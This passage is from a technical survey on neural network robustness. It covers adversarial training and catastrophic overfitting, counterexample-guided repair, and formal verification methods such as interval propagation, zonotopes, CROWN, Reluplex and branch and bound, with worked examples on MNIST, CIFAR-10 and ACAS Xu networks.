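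Bastani and colleagues then compared the program with the 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues. They used each method to find adversarial inputs for the training images of LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, added those inputs to the training set, and trained the network further. They did this for two rounds and measured every network with both methods.

| LeNet version | Test accuracy | Adversarial frequency by the 2013 search | Adversarial frequency by the linear program |
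|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on the search's inputs | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on the program's inputs | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Two rounds of fine-tuning on the search's inputs cut the number of vulnerable images by a quarter as measured by the search, but only from 715 to about 697 of the 10,000 test images as measured by the linear program. The linear program's count was about 689 after the first round, so the second round made it slightly worse. Fine-tuning on the linear program's inputs improved both measures.

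The comparison was not quite even. Rounding an image to whole pixel values can undo a perturbation, so inputs used for fine-tuning had to make the wrong class win by a set margin. This margin was 3.0 for the program but only 0.15 for the search, which found far fewer inputs at higher margins. The program's inputs were therefore stronger, which may explain part of their advantage. But the main finding, that the search's measure exaggerated the improvement, doesn't depend on this difference in margins.

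The linear program helped much less on CIFAR-10. After one round of fine-tuning on the adversarial inputs it found, the adversarial frequency of a larger network fell only from 61.5% to 59.6%. The severity improved from 2.82 to 3.88 pixel levels, so the remaining adversarial inputs were a little farther from the original images but still very close to them. Bastani and colleagues concluded that large networks would need new techniques.

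The program also does not prove that any image is robust. It overestimates the radius, so its frequencies, including the 5.03%, are lower bounds on the share of test images that are vulnerable. Such bounds can be loose. At the same ε, the one-step attack found an adversarial input for only one of the 10,000 test images on the original LeNet, while the program found them for about 715.

### Catastrophic overfitting

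Adversarial training with N-step PGD takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training, so researchers have long wanted to use a single step instead. But one-step training can produce a network that resists only one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues saw this at large ε. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, later found that the failure can happen suddenly during training and named it catastrophic overfitting. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with the plain one-step attack at ε = 8/255, correctly classified 85.18% of unaltered images but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack.

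Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone testing with only the one-step attack would have concluded that robustness had doubled.

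They attribute the collapse to a loss of local linearity. A single step finds the worst point in the ball if the gradient is the same throughout the ball. They measured local linearity by the cosine of the angle between the gradients at x and at a random nearby point. This cosine is 1 for a linear function and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. It fell sharply during the collapse. The network had become so curved that the single step no longer reached inputs with a high loss, although the ball still contained many.

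To remedy this, Wong and colleagues started the single step from a random point in the ball. With a slightly longer step, this gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD after 12 minutes of training, compared with 50.69% after 69 minutes for PGD training with the same speed-ups. They suggested that random starts help by making the training inputs more varied.

A random start also shortens the average perturbation, which keeps it where the network is closer to linear. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion shortened the step to 7/255 without any randomness, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, against 45.60% with random starts. This showed that the benefit doesn't come from variety. The remedy worked up to ε = 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was 0%. It can also fail with longer training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from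 about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which penalizes disagreement between the gradients at x and at a nearby random point. It prevented the collapse in their tests even at larger ε, but computing the extra gradients makes it slow.

*SORA* (2026) groups the many later remedies into methods that add randomness, methods that penalise signs of collapse, and methods that adjust the step size during training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same networks, training schedule and data. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Multi-step training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took more than twice as long. Several fast methods were still unreliable. One averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, and one of the best on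 CIFAR-10 fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where multi-step training reached 26.90%.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, explains why training doesn't repair the damage. In a plain one-step run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, with most of the fall taking only 75 batches of images. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which remained robust throughout the collapse. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed about 70% of the robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

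Pan's fix is to test the network after every epoch with ten-step PGD on held-out images, and to reset the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best. Pan applied this to a method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the fix, none of the four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. The fix can't prevent collapse in plain one-step training, because the running average eventually drifts too. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

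Using a stronger attack as a monitor is sensible, but it can also miss a loss of robustness. During the collapse Pan recorded, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, so a monitor with too few steps would have shown an improvement. In one run without the reset, even accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images vanished. Pan knows of no statistic from the held-out images that detects this kind of failure.

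### Training on a verifier's counterexamples

Training inputs can also come from a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that a property holds for every input in a region or to find an input that violates it, called a counterexample. This idea is older than the 2013 work on adversarial inputs. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) studied a small network that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its six joints. They wanted to know whether the network could ever predict a position outside a safe range. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre.

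The tool NeVer replaces the network's smooth activation function with a coarser version that gives an interval of possible values instead of a single one. If all the coarse network's outputs stay within the safe range, so do the real network's. If the coarse network leaves the range for some input, NeVer runs the real network on that input. If the real network stays within the range, the counterexample is spurious, and NeVer tries again with a finer approximation. The tool found joint angles for which the network predicted positions beyond 0.55 metres, and proved in about six seconds that no prediction would go beyond 0.575 metres.

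Pulina and Tacchella added the *spurious* counterexamples to the training set. They reasoned that each one marks a weak spot, since the network would violate the limit there if its answers were slightly less precise. They report that retraining on these inputs produced safer networks.

Later methods repeat a loop of verification and repair, usually with genuine counterexamples. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe it as follows:

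1. Run a verifier on the network.
2. If it proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the counterexample to a list.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network satisfies the property on every input in the list while still performing well on its original task, and return to step 1.

This resembles adversarial training, but it stops only when the verifier has proved the property, so a repaired network is guaranteed to satisfy it. However, the loop might never stop, because the region contains infinitely many inputs, each round deals with one, and each repair can create a new violation somewhere else. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for linear classifiers and for single ReLU neurons. They also constructed a case with an unbounded input region in which it runs forever. They could not determine whether it always ends when the property is the L∞ robustness of a whole network.

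In theory, it matters which counterexample the verifier returns, because the loop can run forever if the counterexamples are arbitrary instead of the worst ones. In their experiments on an MNIST network and on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, stopping at the first counterexample was faster than searching for the worst. The worst counterexamples often saved some rounds, but finding them usually took more time than they saved. Attacks can speed up the loop further by finding counterexamples quickly, as long as a verifier does the final check.

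Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, prove that a finite list of inputs could be enough to ensure the correct label throughout the ε-ball. They require the correct class to win by at least a small margin δ on every listed input. If the rate at which the network's scores can change is limited, the label is then also correct in a small neighbourhood of each listed input, and finitely many neighbourhoods can cover the whole ball. By the same argument, the repair loop must end if every repair succeeds and the rate limit holds throughout, because no new counterexample can fall inside an old neighbourhood.

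But the number of neighbourhoods can be enormous. If each neighbourhood were a box half as wide as the ε-ball around an MNIST image, covering the ball would take 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) of them. Repair is practical only because correcting one input often corrects many others far outside its guaranteed neighbourhood. Zhao and Kronqvist start from a small given set of adversarial inputs and judge the result by how often attacks succeed, because they think full verification would take too much computation.

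## What does it mean to verify a region of inputs?

A verifier needs an exact statement to prove. For an image x with correct class y, let m(x′) be the margin of class y at another input x′. A classifier is locally robust on a region B around x if

for every x′ in B, m(x′) > 0

B is usually an ε-ball, as in the definition that Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. A ReLU network's margin changes continuously, and the ball includes its own edge, so some input in the ball has the lowest margin of all. The statement is therefore true exactly when

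min over x′ in B of m(x′) > 0

Every input in a region gets the right label if the lowest margin over the region is positive, so checking that one number replaces checking infinitely many inputs. For the one-input classifier with margin 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 0.3), the lowest margin on |x| ≤ 0.6 is 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1, so every input there gets the right label. On |x| ≤ 0.7, the lowest margin is −0.2, so some inputs get the wrong label.

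A proof needs only a positive lower bound on the minimum margin over the region, not the exact minimum. An attack can't supply this bound because it evaluates individual points, where the margin is always at least as high as the minimum.

Definitions differ on which label every input in the ball must get. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, require the label the network gives x, while *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) requires the correct label. The two definitions are equivalent when the network labels x correctly. If it mislabels x, a proof of the *Reluplex* property shows that the network makes the same mistake throughout the ball.

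### Searching for a counterexample

Verifiers usually check the negation of the property, that some x′ in B has m(x′) ≤ 0. They return SAT (satisfiable) if such an input exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does, terms borrowed from logic solvers. For local robustness, a SAT result comes with an adversarial input, and UNSAT means that the property is proved.

With ten classes, a user can split the question into nine, one for each wrong label. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) took an MNIST image of a 3 and asked whether a small network could label it a 4 if each pixel changed by up to 8% of the intensity range, with a border of pixels held fixed. After 1 minute and 47 seconds, the tool returned UNSAT, meaning that no such change exists. At 12%, it had no answer after four hours. The proof at 8% excludes only the label 4, so the network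 could still label an altered copy an 8.

Sometimes the user wants a partial guarantee like this. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that reads traffic lights. The car must never mistake green for red or red for green, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 if it proves robustness, −1 if it finds a counterexample, and 0 if the result is inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it never returns 0.

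Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Completeness is much harder, and in practice it nearly always depends on the verifier having enough time. Katz and colleagues proved that the method behind their verifier, Reluplex, is sound and complete, but users of complete verifiers set time limits, and a verifier that runs out of time has to return "unknown".

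A timeout leaves the question undecided, so treating it as a refutation can mislead. De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on breast cancer data. They asked which of its nine inputs could change without affecting the label. A standard procedure marked three inputs as decisive, but the verifier had found a counterexample for only one of them. It had timed out on the other two, so they might not have affected the label at all.

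When a verifier answers "unknown" for some images in a test set, certified accuracy can be lower than robust accuracy. Suppose the verifier proves that the network is robust on 50 of 100 images, the network mislabels another 40 images or altered copies of them, and 10 remain unknown. Certified accuracy, the share of images with a proof, is 50%, while robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%.

### Narrowing down the robustness radius

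Attacks and verifiers bound the robustness radius from opposite sides. An adversarial input at distance 0.05 shows that the radius is at most 0.05. A proof for the ball of size 0.025 shows that it is at least 0.025. Proofs carry over to smaller balls and counterexamples to larger ones, so a binary search works:

1. Start with a size known to be safe and a larger one known to be unsafe.
2. Run the verifier on the ball halfway between them.
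3. If the answer is UNSAT, raise the lower end to that size. If it is SAT, reduce the upper end to the distance of the counterexample.
4. Repeat until the two ends are close enough.

For the one-input classifier, starting with bounds of 0 and 1 on the radius, the verifier would prove robustness at 0.5, refute it at 0.75, prove it at 0.625 and refute it at 0.6875. Even without using the exact distances of the counterexamples, these four queries place the radius, which is about 0.633, between 0.625 and 0.6875.

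Each query halves the bracket, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold. Ehlers used this search on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. In each of 100 cases, the search took five queries to find the radius to within 0.002 on a range from 0 to 0.05.

The queries can differ greatly in cost. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one of the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, at five ball sizes:

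| Ball size | First input | Fifth input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Proved in 57 s | Proved in 6 s |
| 0.025 | Proved in 609 s | Proved in 221 s |
| 0.05 | Refuted in 24 s | Proved in 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | Refuted in 239 s | Proved in 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | Refuted in 135 s | Proved in 14,560 s |

The first input's radius is between 0.025 and 0.05, and the fifth's is more than 0.1. For the fifth input, verifying a ball ten times as wide took over two thousand times as long.

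When a query times out, the bracket stops shrinking. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to find the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 MNIST images on a fully connected network. A standard verifier did this within the time limit for 160 images. Their improved version did it for 185 by reusing what it had already ruled out in larger balls, which must also be impossible in the smaller balls inside them. For most of the images, even a complete verifier left a bracket wider than 0.001.

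### A labelled image as a partial specification

Software verification normally starts from a specification, a formal description of what the program should do, but image classifiers have none. Ehlers points out how hard it would be to write down what distinguishes a 2 from a 7 in all common handwriting styles, which is why people train networks for the task. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, say that image classification has no formal specification "in the usual sense", because the ideal is to match human perception.

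Local robustness avoids this problem. Someone has already labelled the image, and a slightly altered copy should have the same label, so the image, its label and a radius give a precise requirement that a program can check. Every labelled dataset therefore provides thousands of specifications. This convenience is probably a large part of why local robustness became the standard property for image classifiers.

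The specification is partial because it covers only the balls around particular images. At ε = 0.1, the ball around an MNIST image fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the space of possible images. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but nearly all the digits that people will write in future also lie outside the balls.

The requirement also assumes that every input in the region truly belongs to the same class, and no verifier checks this. Huang and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and leave the choice of region to the user. If the assumption is false, a proof guarantees that the network mislabels some inputs, and a "counterexample" may be an input that the network labels correctly.

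Comparing two images with different labels can show that ε is too large. Under the L∞ norm, their ε-balls overlap if no pixel differs by more than 2ε, and then no classifier can be correct throughout both balls. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, every pair of balls overlaps at ε = 0.5, because an image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of any image. At ε = 0.1, the balls do not overlap if even one pixel is black in one image and white in the other.

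Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption, because a ball could still contain an ambiguous digit that is in no dataset. Some unaltered images are also ambiguous. Ehlers shows an MNIST "2" that people can hardly identify, and even a tiny ball around such an image may be a poor specification.

Gopinath and colleagues derive the regions from the data instead. They group the labelled inputs into clusters and keep splitting any cluster with mixed labels until every cluster has a single label. A verifier then checks each cluster's region. The labelled points are some evidence that the inputs in a region belong together, but they are the only evidence, and Gopinath and colleagues warn that inputs near a cluster's edge could have other labels.

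### Conditions on inputs and outputs

Local robustness is one case of a more general property, that every input satisfying a condition P produces an output satisfying a condition Q. For robustness, P is "x′ is in the ε-ball" and Q is "the margin is positive". The robot-arm property that Pulina and Tacchella checked in 2010 has the same form, where P covers all allowed joint angles and Q limits the predicted position.

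P can also describe the kind of noise a scanner might produce. Ehlers kept the border of the image of a 3 fixed and allowed any change to the other pixels, as long as the changes to neighbouring pixels differed by at most 0.05. A pixel could then change a lot, but only if the pixels around it changed by similar amounts. The verifier proved in about nine minutes that the network would never label such an image a 4. In another query, P allowed every possible image and Q concerned only the scores. The verifier found an image whose score for "2" was at least 30 points above every other score, and proved that no image gives "2" a lead of 50 points.

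The inputs to ACAS Xu have physical meanings, so engineers can write conditions directly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls ACAS Xu the oldest benchmark in the field. Its 45 networks were a prototype replacement for an advice table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes the distance between two aircraft, their directions and their speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It recommends the one with the lowest score.

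One property covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft, with both at high speed. In every such situation, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues checked this and nine other properties, including these:

| Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
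| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Never score "clear of conflict" as the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | Unknown for the one network tested |

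The two kinds of refutation had different causes. In the "weak left" case, the network's advice differed from that of the table it was meant to replace, and its developers planned to retrain it. The behaviour behind the 35 refutations turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the requirement was too strict. A counterexample proves that the network violates the specification, but a person has to decide which one to change.

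### Local and global robustness

A local proof covers only the surroundings of one image, whereas global robustness would cover all images at once. In its simplest form, global robustness requires that for all inputs x and x′,

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then x and x′ get the same label

No useful classifier satisfies this condition. An image that the network labels 3 can be changed into one that it labels 8 in steps of at most ε. Ten steps are enough when ε = 0.1. The label has to change at some step, and the images just before and after that step violate the condition. Gopinath and colleagues note that the simple version of the condition fails at legitimate boundaries between classes.

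Katz and colleagues therefore require only that each score differ by no more than a set tolerance between x and x′. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) keeps the condition on labels but applies it only when the network's confidence at x is above a threshold. Classes can then still have boundaries, as long as the network's confidence is low near them. A network whose confidence never exceeds the threshold satisfies the condition trivially. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) relaxes the condition further by ignoring label changes when the new prediction has low confidence.

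All these versions are harder to verify than local robustness. Refuting a global property takes a pair of inputs, where a local one takes a single input, so *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats the global property as a relation between two runs of the network. Katz and colleagues encoded it as two copies of the network with inputs at most ε apart. For an ACAS Xu network, this raises the number of ReLUs from 300 to 600, which squares the number of possible on-off combinations.

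Global robustness is also harder to verify because the region is no longer small. In a small ball around one image, many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout, so a verifier can treat them as linear. Far fewer ReLUs are fixed in this way over the whole input space. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* reports a tool that handles networks ten times larger than earlier tools could, but most work on image classifiers still concerns local robustness.

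### Why the early papers wanted proofs

Before the 2013 work on adversarial inputs, Pulina and Tacchella argued for verification on grounds of industrial safety. Engineers used neural networks only in the least critical systems, mainly because nobody had an effective way to assure their safety. Testing every input was impossible, and testing a sample gave only a probabilistic guarantee. Their robot-arm network had an estimated error of 2.4 centimetres on new inputs, which they considered very satisfactory, but its predictions could still fall 20 centimetres outside the safe range.

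Huang and colleagues started from adversarial inputs and self-driving cars. They distinguished a classifier's average error from the safety of an individual decision, and objected that existing attacks explored only part of the region around an image. Their own method replaces the region with a finite set of points and checks every one. Stored images have finitely many pixel values, but changing each of 784 pixels by at most one brightness level gives up to 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, images. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that a search in such small steps would be impractical. Katz and colleagues objected that, with coarser steps, the result depends on the assumption that no adversarial inputs lie between the points.

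Ehlers made the most modest case, arguing that verifying correct behaviour in all cases is unrealistic because no complete specification of a digit exists. Engineers can instead describe sets of conditions in which they know the right answer and check that the network gives it throughout each set. This would help with certification and show engineers where the network fails.

Katz and colleagues combined the two arguments. Developers had tested the earlier collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a fault somewhere among a network's infinitely many inputs. Katz and colleagues also observed that methods existed for finding adversarial inputs, but "the ability to verify their absence is limited". Earlier dedicated verifiers had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, while each ACAS Xu network had 300 ReLUs in six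 hidden layers.

The case for checking whole regions therefore applies wherever a rare failure matters and there are too many inputs to test, even if there is no attacker. Adversarial inputs made these checks more urgent for image classifiers.

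## How can infinitely many inputs be checked at once?

A verifier calculates with sets of values instead of single values. If every input in a region gives a neuron a value between −0.3 and 1.3, the verifier can compute what the next layer does to that whole range. To keep the computation manageable, it usually replaces the true set with a larger, simpler one, called a relaxation. The resulting lower bound on the margin is valid but often lower than the true minimum. Verification methods differ mainly in how loose this bound is and how they tighten it.

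### Three methods on one small network

Consider a classifier with two inputs and the margin

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1

At the input (1, 0.5), the margin is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the label is correct. With ε = 0.4, x₁ can be anything from 0.6 to 1.4 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The task is to prove that the margin stays positive over this whole square.

Interval arithmetic keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and the difference z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 1.3. The first ReLU is therefore at least 0.7 and the second at most 1.3, which gives

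m ≥ 0.7 − 1.3 − 0.1 = −0.7

The bound is negative, so the answer is "unknown". The calculation combines two worst cases that can't occur together, because the sum is 0.7 only when x₁ = 0.6, and the difference is 1.3 only when x₁ = 1.4.

A better method keeps formulas in x₁ and x₂ for as long as possible. The sum is never negative in the square, so the first ReLU is simply x₁ + x₂. The second ReLU bends at z = 0, but it never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, 0.8125z + 0.24375. Putting this line in its place gives

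m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.8125(x₁ − x₂) − 0.24375 − 0.1 = 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.34375

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at (0.6, 0.1), where it equals −0.05. This is slightly below zero, so the answer is still "unknown". The true margin at that point is 0.1, so the point is not a counterexample. The bound is too low because the line lies 0.15 above the ReLU there.

Splitting on the sign of z removes the error. If z ≥ 0, the second ReLU equals z, so m = 2x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.1. If z < 0, the second ReLU is zero, so m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.6. Every input in the square belongs to one of these cases, so the classifier is robust there.

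The exact robustness radius is 0.45, because x₂ can then fall to 0.05, where 2x₂ − 0.1 reaches zero. At ε = 0.5, the ball contains the input (1, 0), whose margin is −0.1. Repeating the three calculations for other values of ε shows how far each method can go:

| Method | Lower bound on m at ε = 0.4 | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.7 | 0.225 |
| One line above the ReLU | −0.05 | 0.383 |
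| Splitting on the sign of z | 0.1 | 0.45 |

### Passing boxes and zonotopes through the layers

Interval propagation applies the first method to a whole network. If a layer's inputs have centres c and can deviate from them by up to r, the outputs of Wx + b have centres Wc + b and can deviate by up to |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The verifier applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval and moves on to the next layer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the errors build up because each later layer starts from a box that is already too large.

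Interval propagation is the simplest case of abstract interpretation, a general technique for analysing programs. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier encloses the input region in a shape, pushes the shape through the network so that at each layer it contains every value the network can produce from that region, and checks the property on the final shape. The shape can be a box, a zonotope or a more general polyhedron.

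AI2, a verifier from 2018, used zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, which range from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ = 1 + 0.4e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.4e₂, so

x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 + 0.4e₁ + 0.4e₂ and x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 + 0.4e₁ − 0.4e₂

Both formulas contain the same e₁, so much of its effect cancels when the network subtracts one value from the other. Intervals don't record that both values depend on e₁, so interval arithmetic can't use this cancellation to tighten the bounds.

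A linear layer turns one zonotope into another without any error. So does a stable ReLU, whose input has the same sign throughout the region, because it is linear there. Only an unstable ReLU, whose input can have either sign, introduces error. DeepZ, a later verifier, encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a noise term to cover the gap between them. In the example, the lines are 0.8125z and 0.8125z + 0.24375, and the margin becomes about 0.872 + 0.075e₁ + 0.725e₂ − 0.122e₃. Its lowest value is still −0.05, because only the upper line affects the minimum when the ReLU has a negative weight.

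### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) generalised the second method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Their algorithm, CROWN, starts at the margin and works backwards:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output with a line in its input. Use a line below the ReLU if the weight is positive and a line above it if the weight is negative.
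3. Substitute the formula for that input, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the pixels are left.

The result is a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over an L∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, as for any linear classifier. For the small network, this minimum is 0.75 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.05.

Drawing the lines for an unstable ReLU requires a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its input. CROWN finds these bounds by running the same procedure for every neuron in every earlier layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows polynomially, as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also handles smooth functions such as tanh, using tangents and chords as the lines.

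The best line above an unstable ReLU is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins its end points. Below the ReLU, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. DeepZ and the earlier Fast-Lin give the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN instead sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. This change raised the average L∞ radius that Zhang and colleagues could prove by 21% on an MNIST network and by 26% on a CIFAR-10 network, though the radii were still small, at about 0.01 and 0.0017. DeepPoly, a verifier from 2019, also lets the two slopes differ.

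The smallest area doesn't always give the best bound. For example, ReLU(z) − 0.5z equals |z|/2, so its minimum for z between −0.3 and 1.3 is 0. CROWN's rule picks α = 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.15, but α = 0.5 gives exactly 0. The method in *Fast and Complete* (2020), now known as α-CROWN, therefore adjusts all the α values by gradient steps to raise the final bound. If the search stops early, the lower bound is weaker but still valid.

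### Why the exact question is hard

None of these relaxations can decide every case. A complete verifier could do so by solving a linear program for each of the 2ⁿ on-off combinations of n ReLUs, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs.

Katz and colleagues proved that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete, so no shortcut is likely to work for all networks. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but a fast method for finding a counterexample whenever one exists would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

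Their proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". A slightly simplified version of the translation gives each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and builds the margin as a sum of two kinds of term:

- For each clause, such as the one above, add ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)). For inputs of 0 and 1, this is zero exactly when the clause is true.
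- For each input x, add x − ReLU(2x − 1). Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends, so it penalises values that are neither true nor false.

The region of all inputs between 0 and 1 is an ε-ball of size 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. No term is ever negative, so the margin fails to be positive only where all the terms are zero, and such an input is a choice of values that satisfies every clause. Deciding local robustness for this network therefore decides the 3-SAT problem. (Katz and colleagues use a different expression to keep the inputs near 0 or 1, which, as printed, also accepts 0.5.)

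NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a trained network may be easier to verify than one built from a logic puzzle. Complete verifiers try to exploit this difference.

### Switches and lazy repair

Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a switch d that must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU has input z between l and u and output a, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

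With d = 0, the constraints force a = 0 and z ≤ 0. With d = 1, they force a = z and z ≥ 0. The encoding is therefore exact, and a standard solver can minimize the margin. The solver normally starts by allowing fractional values of d, which turns the problem into a linear program. In the example, eliminating the fractional d gives a ≤ 0.8125z + 0.24375, the same upper line as before. The solver then splits the problem into cases as needed by fixing switches such as d to 0 or 1.

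Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' own verifier, puts off splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, which gives every variable a trial value and keeps adjusting values that break a constraint. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1:

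1. Every variable starts at 0, so the output is too small. Raise it to 0.5.
2. The two ReLU outputs must now add up to 0.5. Raise the first one to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is impossible. Raise its input to 0.5.
4. That input equals x, so set x to 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5 and its output is already 0, so everything agrees.

The verifier has found the answer x = 0.5 without splitting on either ReLU. In tests, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after five repairs had failed to settle it.

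When a split leads to a contradiction, Reluplex looks for the earlier split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, Reluplex undoes the last three at once, because no choice for those three could have prevented it.

### Splitting only where the bounds are loose

Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines case splits with fast relaxations. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin for the whole region. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier checks whether the relaxation's worst point is a real counterexample. If it isn't, the verifier splits the region into two cases and repeats the process for each. Once it has fixed the sign of every unstable ReLU's input, the network is linear in each remaining case, so a linear program gives an exact answer.

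Many ReLUs never need a split, as the small network shows. For ε up to 0.25, both of its ReLUs are stable, so linear bounds are exact. Between 0.25 and 0.383, the second ReLU is unstable, but the bound is still positive. The proof needs a split only from 0.383 onward, and the first ReLU remains stable throughout. In larger networks, fixing one ReLU also narrows the possible inputs of others and can make them stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the rest. The exponential growth in computation therefore depends on the number of unstable ReLUs, not just the size of the network.

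A verifier can also split the input box. Cutting the example's square at x₂ = 0.5 gives two halves with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.7, which completes the proof. Cutting it at x₁ = 1 leaves one half with a bound of exactly 0, which would need another cut. A good choice of split can therefore save a lot of computation. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu networks, which have five, because smaller boxes make every relaxation tighter. Images have too many pixels for this, so verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead.

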